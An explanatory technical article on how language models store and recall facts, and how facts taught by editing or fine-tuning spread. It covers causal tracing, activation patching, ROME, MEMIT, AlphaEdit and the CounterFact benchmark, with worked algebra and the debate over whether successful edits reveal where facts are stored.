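# How facts taught to a language model are stored, retrieved and spread to other contexts

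## What it means to teach a model a fact, and two explanations of why it spreads

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues, and it picks up facts from the very large body of text it is trained on. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", almost any such model continues with "Paris". Facts go out of date, and models also learn errors, so developers look for ways to teach new facts to a model that has already been trained. Researchers also teach models falsehoods in experiments, because it is easier to tell where the model learned them. If a model starts placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it almost certainly learned this from the experimenter and not from its original training text.

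Teaching a model a fact can go wrong in two ways. The model may give the new fact when a question uses the wording it was trained on, but the old fact when the question is reworded. Or the new fact may affect answers it shouldn't, so that a model taught that one landmark is in Rome puts other landmarks there too. Both failures raise the question of how a fact spreads, or fails to spread, from the sentences that taught it to other contexts. One possible explanation is that these contexts use the same internal representations, so a change made for one affects the rest. Another is that training only made certain answers more likely, whatever the question. Telling these apart requires some idea of what happens inside the model between prompt and answer.

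### From prompt to "Paris"

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside models, gives the example of a Llama model that splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

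From then on each token position carries one running vector, the residual stream. A layer never replaces this vector outright; it adds to it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector h at one position after layer l is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) comes from the layer's attention part and m(l) from its feed-forward part. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no computing of its own, and whatever one layer writes into it stays there for later layers to read, unless one of them actively deletes it.

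Attention moves information between positions, but each position can receive it only from itself and earlier positions. The model therefore cannot use "Tower" at the position of "Eiffel". The position of "Tower" is the first where the whole name is available, which is why so many experiments intervene at the last token of a subject.

The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector it finds there by a first weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and so obtains a longer vector k; it then multiplies k by a second matrix W, and adds the result, v = Wk, to the stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory. The key k identifies the subject, and the value v carries what the model has on record about it. (Attention has "keys" and "values" of its own, which are something else.)

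On the usual account of factual recall, the feed-forward layers write attributes of the tower into the stream at "Tower", and attention in later layers carries the attribute needed to complete the prompt to the final position, "of". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) supports both parts of this account. Replacing the vectors at the subject's position with ones from early layers, before the attributes had built up, cut the rate at which attention extracted the right answer by up to 50%. Attention also selects among the attributes, since the right answer ranked, on average, only about 1,000th among the candidate tokens in the subject's own vector before attention brought it to the top.

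In the last step, the unembedding, the model compares the final vector at "of" with one direction for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score (a logit), and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should have by far the highest probability. Researchers can also apply the unembedding early, to the vector at any layer and position, a technique called the logit lens. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying it to the vector at "Tower" in layer 20 puts "France" first and "Paris" third.

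### Three ways to supply a fact

Experiments on taught facts mostly represent each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). A triple isn't tied to any particular sentence, so many different prompts can be used to test for the same object, and a model may give that object in response to some of them but not others.

A model produces each token from its weights and the text in the prompt. The easiest way to supply a fact is to write it into the prompt. The model can use it immediately, but the weights don't change, so the fact is lost when the prompt is removed.

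Model editing changes the weights directly. The editor picks a subject and a new object, then computes an update to chosen weights, often in a single feed-forward layer, and leaves the rest unchanged.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of texts. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token in those texts given the tokens before it. The texts may be bare statements, questions with answers, or, in synthetic document fine-tuning, many model-written documents that treat the fact as true. Because adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trained only a small addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. For GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable values by a factor of up to 10,000.

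### Held, retrieved, spread

Asking whether a model knows a fact combines three questions: where the model stores the fact, which prompts retrieve it, and how far it spreads to other contexts. The answer to one is poor evidence about the other two.

A model can store a fact but be unable to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model trained on invented biographies predicted the first token of each biographical detail with over 99% accuracy, so the details were somewhere in its weights. But after further training on questions about half of the people, it answered almost no questions about the other half correctly.

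A successful edit also doesn't show where the original fact was stored. Even if changing one layer makes the model answer "Rome", changing another might have worked as well. Meng and colleagues themselves conjecture that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact.

Spread is any effect a taught fact has on answers to prompts unlike those used to teach it. Some spread is desirable. For example, a model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also say that the tower is in Italy. Leakage is spread to a context where the fact or the answer does not belong, as when the same model says that the Louvre is in Rome too.

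### Two explanations

According to the shared-representation explanation, a fact spreads because training changes internal vectors that the network also produces or reads when it processes other prompts. Suppose training changes what the network writes into the stream at "Tower". Every later computation that reads that position then receives the new information, whether the prompt asks for the city, the country or the nearest airport. Spread should therefore depend on how similar the internal vectors are. The fact should spread to paraphrases, synonyms for the subject and consequences of the fact, and to similar subjects before dissimilar ones, whether or not that spread is wanted.

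Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, give causal evidence for this on a small scale. They trained 278 small transformers, differing only in random seed, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines joining cities, with examples that never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. Accuracy on mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although all the models had reached nearly the same loss in their original training. Yang and Park then trained two of the poor models to copy the internal vectors of one of the best. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on mixed examples rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When the poor models were trained to copy the good model's output probabilities instead, accuracy stayed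 at about 0.07. The experiment taught a skill in a toy world rather than a fact, so it bears on taught facts only by analogy. The result also appeared in two small models of ordinary language, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes a related experiment that comes closer to teaching facts. It fine-tuned a model of this kind on 100 invented "Atlantis" cities and found that how well the cities carried over from one task to another correlated with how similar the tasks' representations were. This is only a correlation, because the experiment did not include the copying step that Yang and Park's argument relies on.

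The output-level explanation is that a fact appears to spread because training has made certain words, or a certain kind of answer, more likely regardless of meaning. Training on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome" rewards a high probability for "Rome" after those words but does nothing to keep that probability low elsewhere. If this explanation is right, the spread should depend on the words of the training sentence or the type of answer, and the model's answers should show no reasoning from the fact. For example, the model might well answer "Rome" when asked which country the tower is in.

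Edited models do make this kind of mistake. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model edited to make Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. Asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, it answers "Steve Jobs". Across many such two-step questions, the average probability that GPT-J gave the taught object rose from 0.27% before editing to 41.03% after an edit with ROME, a method that rewrites one feed-forward layer. Another symptom, reported in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), is that some editing methods leave the model predicting the new fact with 98–99% probability, well above what an unedited model gives the facts it already knows.

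Both explanations can hold at once, even for a single edit. In the GPT-J experiment, the edit raised the probability of the correct two-step answer from 5.20% to 17.96%, but it increased much more the probability that the model would simply output the taught name.

A short piece of algebra shows why the two are hard to pull apart. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, model factual recall as one large memory of keys and answers, and ask what a single training step on a new fact does to an old one. Write k for the key of the new subject and k′ for the key of an old subject. Write t for the output direction of the taught answer, c for that of any candidate answer, and e for the average output direction under the model's current prediction. With learning rate η, the score of the candidate for the old subject changes by

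η × [c · (t − e)] × [k · k′]

The first bracket determines how strongly the step pushes the model towards each answer. The second is the overlap between the two subjects' keys, and it determines which old facts the step affects. If the model learns that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece, its answer for Milan shifts towards Greece in proportion to the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. This is a simple case of the shared-representation explanation. But if all keys had a large component in common, the second bracket would be sizeable for every subject. "Greece" would then become more likely everywhere, and the result would look like what the output-level explanation predicts.

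Kaplan and colleagues tested the overlap term with four kinds of invented place name, from codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee to blends of real names such as Bergadena (Bergamo and Pasadena). The average cosine similarity between these names' vectors and those of real cities, where 1 means the same direction, ranged from 0.45 for the codes to 0.71 for the blends. After fine-tuning on 10,000 facts about one kind of name, accuracy on questions the model used to get right fell by 2.1 percentage points with the codes and 10.3 with the blends, with the other two kinds in between. The answers were always country names, so a purely output-level account would have predicted much the same damage from all four kinds. But Kaplan and colleagues describe the accounts as not mutually exclusive, and they list another, that new facts crowd out old ones when storage runs short. Crowding should depend on the number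 of facts, which was the same for all four kinds of name.

### What the tests can show

The simplest tests paraphrase the question, keeping the subject and relation but changing the wording. For example, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) replaces "is located in" with "is situated in". A model that passes does not depend on the exact training sentence. But these tests hardly distinguish the two explanations, because a model that outputs "Rome" for any question about the tower would pass them all.

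Questions about a fact's consequences distinguish the two explanations better, because the right answer is no longer the taught word. A correct answer still may not come from inference, since the output directions for "Rome" and "Italy" may be so close that raising one word's score also raises the other's. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because the model needs a second fact and has to combine it with the new one, and it may fail at either step for reasons unrelated to how it stores the new fact.

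Researchers measure leakage with unrelated prompts, and the result depends heavily on which ones they pick. Zhang and colleagues found that after ROME edits, GPT-J gave the taught object an average probability of 54.15% on other questions about the same subject (when was Microsoft founded?) but only 2.51% on the same question about other subjects (who founded Amazon?). A test that used only other subjects would therefore have shown little leakage from ROME. With plain fine-tuning, the averages were 37.5% for the same subject and 56.46% for other subjects.

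Other tests examine the model's internal vectors. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from these vectors, such as whether a city is in Europe. If it works on examples it has not seen, the vectors contain that information in an easily readable form. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, and the same caution applies to the logit lens. A probe may also predict little about the results of later training. Yang and Park ran one on their 278 models before fine-tuning, and the top-scoring tenth included 7 of the 15 models that later generalised well, which is much better than chance but missed the other 8.

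Researchers find out what information a model uses by changing its internal state. In activation patching, they save an internal vector from a run on one prompt and paste it into a run on a similar prompt. When Lincroft and colleagues pasted the layer-20 vector from "Tower" into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The vector was therefore enough to carry the tower's location into the other prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters. Pasting from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting the other way tests whether it is necessary. A component can be sufficient without being necessary because networks contain backups that partly compensate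 when another component is disrupted. Each result also concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Swapping between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre finds the parts of the model that process the landmark, while swapping between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds the parts that select which of its attributes to report.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, could restore a failed answer by replacing the vector just before it. A random vector of the same size restored nothing. This control matters because without it, the recovery might have meant only that any large disturbance changes the output.

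Activation patching cannot distinguish a component that adds a taught fact from one that passes it along, because the pasted vector overwrites everything earlier layers had put there. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) swap weights instead. They run the original model but use its fine-tuned copy's weights in chosen components at chosen token positions, which leaves the information already in the residual stream intact. If the taught answer appears, the fine-tuned weights at those places are sufficient to produce it. They are necessary if the answer disappears when the original weights are kept there and the fine-tuned weights are used everywhere else. The method requires the model from both before and after training, and it can locate only what training changed, so it could show where a fine-tuned model gets "Rome" but not where the original stored "Paris".

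## Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome by editing one layer

In 2022, Meng and colleagues investigated where a language model stores a fact such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. Much later research on taught facts builds on their answer or disputes it. To test their answer, they changed a single weight matrix in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, so that it placed the tower in Rome. The edited model completed the taught sentence and also used the new location in other contexts. It wrote as if the tower were in Rome when given a prompt about travelling there from Berlin, and a prompt about nearby sights led it to suggest places in Rome before it had mentioned the city by name. On their project page, Meng and colleagues call this the difference between knowing a fact and saying it. In their sense, a model that knows the fact can use it in other kinds of sentences without also placing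 every other landmark in Rome.

The argument has two steps. The researchers first looked in unedited models for the internal vectors on which a correct answer depends. They then wrote false facts into the weights at that place to see whether the model would adopt them. Both steps have held up fairly well, but people disagree about whether the success of the second is any evidence for the first.

### Tracing a fact

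Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the second prompt is a damaged copy of the first. For example, GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The method runs the model on this prompt three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the experimenter saves the vector at every token position after every layer.
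2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model largely loses track of which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, noise included, except that at one position and one layer the experimenter puts back the vector from the clean run. The remaining layers then run without interference.

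The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of the restored vector. If the effect is large, that one vector carried enough information about the Space Needle to recover the answer, even though most of the model was still processing noisy input.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one. Restoring a single vector recovered up to 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half the loss. The peak was at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, and this early site was the new finding. Restoring vectors in the top layers at the last token of the prompt also had a strong effect, which was expected because the model's answer is computed from that position.

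They then restored the outputs of feed-forward layers and of attention separately. Restoring any one layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored runs of ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward layers and 1.6 for attention. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. They also tried restoring a vector at the subject while holding the feed-forward outputs at that position to their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers now had little effect, while those from higher layers worked about as well as before. The low-layer vectors must therefore act mainly through the feed-forward layers above them, as expected if those layers look up the subject and add stored information about it. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern.

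These are averages, and individual facts can differ from them. When GPT-2 XL names Microsoft as the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive position is "Windows" rather than the last word of the name, and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it is "Mitsubishi". The method also needs heavy noise, because with a third as much, the corrupted run differed too little from the clean one for the effects of single vectors to stand out.

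### Writing a new value into the matrix

Tracing examines vectors that exist only while the model is running. To support the claim that the fact is stored in the weights, Meng and colleagues needed to change the weights, so they designed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. ROME treats the feed-forward layer as a memory in which the matrix W maps keys k to values v.

Put all the keys that the layer already stores side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the corresponding values in a matrix V. ROME assumes that W is the best least-squares fit between them, the matrix for which the total squared error of WK − V is as small as possible. Nobody trained W with that aim, so this is an idealisation. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

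WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The matrix C records how strongly the stored keys lie along each direction. It is a covariance matrix computed without subtracting the mean.

The editor now wants a new matrix Ŵ that still fits the old pairs as well as possible but also satisfies Ŵk = v exactly for one new pair. This is least squares with a constraint, and the standard method introduces a vector of multipliers, Λ. The derivative condition becomes

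ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes VKᵀ and leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Multiplying on the right by C⁻¹, which is symmetric, gives the update:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k and requiring the result to equal v then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the gap between the value the layer should produce and the one it produces now, and the denominator is a single number. The whole change is called "rank-one" because it is one column times one row.

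To get the key k, Meng and colleagues ran the model on short texts that end with the subject, each with a different random opening, and averaged the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token. The random openings help because the vector varies somewhat with the text before the subject. Without them, the overall editing score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1. They estimated C once, from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia text.

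ROME has to search for v because it can't be taken directly from any text. It replaces the layer's output at "Tower" with a trial vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the rest of the model, with its weights frozen, outputs "Rome". A second term in the objective penalises changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model describes the tower as. The search takes at most 20 steps, and a complete edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

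This procedure combines the two explanations of spread. ROME edits a representation of the subject that many later computations use, as the shared-representation explanation requires. But it finds the new vector by raising the probability of one word. That objective doesn't distinguish a vector meaning "located in Rome" from one that makes the model more likely to output "Rome" whenever the tower comes up.

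### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows what the update does to other facts. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that before the edit every key is its own value. The taught key is k = (1, 0) and the desired value is v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and Λ = (−1, 1). The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as required. The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), because it is at right angles to the taught key. But the key (0.8, 0.6), which used to give (0.8, 0.6), now gives (0, 1.4). Its output has shifted by (−0.8, 0.8), which is 0.8 times the change made for the taught key, and 0.8 is the overlap between the two keys. In general the output for another key k′ moves by

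(v − Wk) × [(C⁻¹k) · k′] / [(C⁻¹k) · k]

A subject whose key is similar to the tower's will also receive part of the tower's new value. This effect is the product of a push and an overlap, as in the earlier algebra for a single fine-tuning step.

The example used the identity matrix for C, so it doesn't show what C does. Suppose the taught key is (0.8, 0.6). With the identity, the key (1, 0) would receive 0.8 of the intended change and (0, 1) would receive 0.6. Now suppose that keys in ordinary text lie mostly along the first axis, so that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The shares become 0.38 and 1.15. The update now has less effect on keys in the direction that is common in ordinary text and more effect on keys in the direction that is rare.

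The key identifies little besides the subject. When GPT-J reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" or "The Eiffel Tower was built in", it computes the vector at "Tower" before it reaches the words that state the question, so the new value enters the stream in both cases. That would explain why ROME leaks so much more to other questions about the same subject than to the same question about other subjects, as the previous section reported.

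### CounterFact

Older benchmarks tested little more than whether an edited model produces the taught word, which is easy to achieve. Some also checked for damage using random unrelated facts, although an edit is most likely to damage facts about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements about 20,391 subjects. The model assigns each statement a much lower probability than the truth. Each record includes two paraphrases of the statement and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the same true answer. For the Eiffel Tower, these subjects would be other things in Paris, such as the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées.

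The scoring compares only two answers. A paraphrase counts as a success if the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", and a neighbour counts as a success if "Paris" is still more probable. The results below are for single edits to GPT-J across 2,000 records.

| Method | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 96.6 | 10.3 |
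| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND, a trained network that converts gradients into edits | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Unrestricted fine-tuning made the model give the new answer for nearly every paraphrase, but also for about nine in ten neighbours, as the output-level explanation predicts. Limiting the size of the change protected the neighbours, but the model then failed to give the new answer for half the paraphrases. Only ROME did well on both. On GPT-2 XL, it scored 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbours, compared with 78.1% on neighbours before editing.

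Scoring only two answers makes every method look somewhat better than it is. After a ROME edit to GPT-J, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 99.4 percentage points on the prompt used for the edit and 74.1 on paraphrases. Rewording therefore weakened the fact, but seldom enough to make the old object more likely. CounterFact's neighbour prompts are all about other subjects, so the benchmark cannot detect whether an edit also changes answers to other questions about the edited subject.

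Results were more mixed when the edited models wrote freely. After an edit that put Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL described the island's surroundings as including "the stunning Loch Lomond", a detail that was not part of the edit. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the same model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift", in which the model learns the new fact but loses its knowledge of what the subject is. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. A later section covers whether edits reliably extend to the conclusions that follow from them.

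Meng and colleagues also varied where they made the edit. ROME worked best at the last subject token, and its edits carried over to paraphrases best when made in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. When they edited attention at the late site instead, the model learned the taught sentence reasonably well and left neighbouring subjects unchanged, but the fact did not carry over to paraphrases at all. This pattern matched the tracing results, which they took as confirmation that the model stores its facts in the middle feed-forward layers.

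### From one fact to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time, and repeated edits to the same matrix interfere with one another. In tests on GPT-J, it did well up to 10 edits but was getting worse by 32.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, changed ROME in two ways to produce MEMIT. First, MEMIT solves for all the new facts together and fits them as closely as possible instead of exactly. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the gaps between desired and current values as the columns of R, the update is Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count. If C₀ were the identity in the worked example, this update would move the output only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). Second, MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It finds the vector that the last of these layers should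 leave in the stream at the subject, then edits the layers from lowest to highest, with each supplying an equal share of what is still missing. It recomputes the keys at each layer because every edit changes what the layers above receive.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the damage that edits do to old facts. MEMIT trades off old facts against new ones in a single objective. AlphaEdit instead multiplies the update Δ by a projection matrix P that removes every component lying along the keys of facts it should preserve. For any such key k₀, Pk₀ is zero, so ΔPk₀ is zero too, and the layer's output for that key doesn't change. The method estimates these keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Real keys have at least a small component in every direction, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how heavily the keys use it, is below 0.01. It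 can store new facts only in these free directions.

Both methods improved CounterFact scores considerably when the number of edits was large.

| Model and number of edits | Method | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | No edit | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME, one fact after another | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT, all at once | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 edits in batches of 100 | No edit | 10.6 | 89.5 |
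| | MEMIT | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 94.2 | 67.9 |

ROME's scores near 50% on both tests are no better than random guessing between the two answers, so it had wrecked the model by then. AlphaEdit's advantage depends on the model. After the same 2,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 95.5% on paraphrases and 63.6% on neighbours, while AlphaEdit scored 96.4% and 75.5%. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit's neighbour score still fell by more than 20 points, although in theory preserved facts should not change at all.

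*BetaEdit* (2026) traces the shortfall to the cut-off. The directions that AlphaEdit counts as free still contain a little of the old keys, and the errors accumulate. On Llama 3 8B, the disturbance to preserved facts grew with the number of edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that the free space also has a limited number of dimensions, and that AlphaEdit computes it only once, from a fixed sample. According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), the projection also weakens the edit for a new fact if its key lies largely along protected directions.

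The worked example shows why no projection can remove overlap. Suppose the editor fully protects (0.8, 0.6) and still sets the new value for (1, 0). The matrix that does this shifts the output for (0, 1), which ROME's update left unchanged, by (1.33, −1.33). With only two dimensions, this shift is unavoidable. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which is why the method works as well as it does, but thousands of edits use them up.

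### Do edits work where the facts are?

Meng and colleagues found that, on average across facts, tracing effects peak in the middle layers and edits generalise best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues asked whether the two also match for individual facts. If one fact traces to layer 5 and another to layer 18, is the first better edited at layer 5 and the second at layer 18?

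They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and measured, for each fact and layer, how much of the lost probability returned when they restored a window of five feed-forward layers. They also used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers. For many facts, the most probability returned outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit (counting from 1; these are MEMIT's layers 3 to 8). Some facts peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The edits worked regardless, achieving on average 99% of the largest possible rise in the new object's probability at layer 6, which ROME usually edits, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

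Tracing results did not predict which edits would succeed. Their correlation with edit success was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6. By itself, the choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they look. If ROME works almost perfectly in every layer except the last, tracing has little variation to explain, and the choice of layer is almost bound to explain most of it. But the conclusion also held when Hase and colleagues scored edits on paraphrases or on neighbours, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, or a localisation method that sets vectors to zero instead of adding noise.

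They also tested whether the location of the old fact matters for erasing or strengthening it, even if it is irrelevant to inserting a new one. The location made almost no difference in either case. The connection was strongest in a task of no practical use, in which the editor trains the model to give the correct answer while noise still obscures the subject, as it does in tracing. Even there, and with fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

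This is consistent with the averages, because middle layers can be both the best place to edit most facts and the place where tracing locates most facts, without the second being the reason for the first. But the match doesn't support the inference that Meng and colleagues drew from it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* still credits tracing with drawing attention to feed-forward layers at the last subject token, which are, on average, a good place to edit.

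### Three replies

One reply is that tracing does not measure where a fact is stored. Like other activation patching, it may pick out a vector that merely passes the fact along. Hase and colleagues favour a version of this reply themselves. They suggest that tracing is used to find where the information is, while editing requires finding the best place to intervene, and that these happen to be different places.

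*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring localisation and editing, gives them some support. It traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris with three wordings. The peak was at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". The Space Needle's link to Seattle moved from layer 18 to layer 14 with a similar change in wording. If the peak marked where the weights hold the fact, the words around the subject should not move it. These are only a few examples, and the third wording arguably amounts to a slightly different question, but they make it unclear which single layer a ROME-style edit should target.

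The broader location is much more stable. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two ordinary models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which write by filling in blanks and can use context from both directions. Every position in a diffusion model has access to the whole name, so the usual explanation for why the last subject token matters doesn't apply. Tracing still found the same site in all four models, in early to middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token, although the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at that token. Dream began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the arrangement, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, and Park and Jo chose which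 layers to edit by trying them.

A second reply is that models store facts redundantly. If several layers each hold a copy of "Paris", tracing may pick out one copy while an edit works at another. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) interprets an experiment on Llama 3 8B this way. With many successive edits, editing the one layer that ROME would use did worst, editing a layer chosen by an algorithm did better, and editing that layer together with its neighbours did best. But several layers have more room for new facts than one, so editing several would probably do best wherever the old facts were stored. Redundancy also doesn't explain why the model answers "Rome" after the edit if the other copies of "Paris" are still intact.

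The third reply answers that, and it is the most convincing of the three. An edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. The residual stream is a sum, and ROME finds its new value by optimising through all the later layers, so it can make the vector for "Rome" strong enough to outweigh "Paris", whether an earlier layer has already added "Paris" or a later one will. Hase and colleagues suggest this when they write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also see a difficulty. Randomly reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, so the layer at which information enters should matter. Meng and colleagues had relied on the milder finding that swapping neighbouring layers changes little. The two findings are compatible, but neither explains why an edit works ten layers away from where tracing locates the fact.

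*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that when two components communicate a feature through the residual stream, every feed-forward layer between them probably contains a direction that appears to carry the feature when an experimenter patches it, even if the layer plays no such part in normal operation. Patching along one direction also has roughly the same effect as a rank-one edit of the weights, so a rank-one edit should succeed in these layers whether or not they ever held the fact.

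### What a successful edit proves

The dispute has since widened from ROME to any argument that infers a location from a successful intervention. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) constructed a case in which such an argument looks very strong but is wrong. Earlier work had used linear probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention layers) in a 7-billion-parameter model, and had made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector at those heads. Wang and Veitch first confirmed that this worked much better at the chosen heads than at random ones. By the usual reasoning, this result would show that truthfulness is located in the 16 heads.

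They then replaced the vector computed from averages with a better edit, a small update confined to the chosen heads and trained to make the model prefer truthful answers. It did about as well as training all the heads, but training 16 random heads was often just as effective. When they trained single heads, five of 24 picked at random each matched the result of training all the heads, although probes had found nothing remarkable in any of the five. The chosen heads had originally had an advantage because the first edit was weak.

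Truthfulness is a general tendency, and a model may be easier to push towards a tendency than towards one particular fact, so this doesn't refute the claims about the Eiffel Tower. But it gives reason to be suspicious of ROME's value v, which is also optimised to produce the desired answer. A strong optimiser that can write anywhere in the stream will probably find something that works, which fits the finding of Hase and colleagues that ROME works at almost every layer.

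Researchers who edit models still use tracing, mostly to choose one range of layers for a whole model. *Moir* (2026) picks the seven adjacent layers with the largest total effect, which in Llama-3.1-8B are layers 2 to 8. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the original traces on Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3 to 10. These choices rest on averages, so the finding about individual facts isn't direct evidence against them, but it does remove the main reason to expect them to work well. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) considers tracing hard to justify given how much computation it takes.

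A direct comparison suggests that tracing helps a little. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma 3, which handles images as well as text, and compared three ways of choosing layers. Layers chosen by tracing did slightly better than the last three layers on most measures, for example 95.2% against 94.8% on the edited facts. The largest gain was on a second test of generalisation, 75.0% against 70.9%. Choosing layers afresh for each input raised that score to 76.3% but lowered the main generalisation score from 93.3% to 91.1%. However, the last three layers are a weak baseline. A fairer one would be the best range of layers found by trial and error, the method Park and Jo used.

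The dispute over where facts are stored matters less than it might seem for explaining how they spread. ROME made a change at one token position, in a layer that processes the subject, and the change also affected wordings that weren't used in the edit. A late attention edit that taught the model the same sentence didn't affect them. This is causal evidence that the vector at the subject is a shared representation that the model uses across many prompts. It would remain so even if the weights that originally held "Paris" turned out to be somewhere else.

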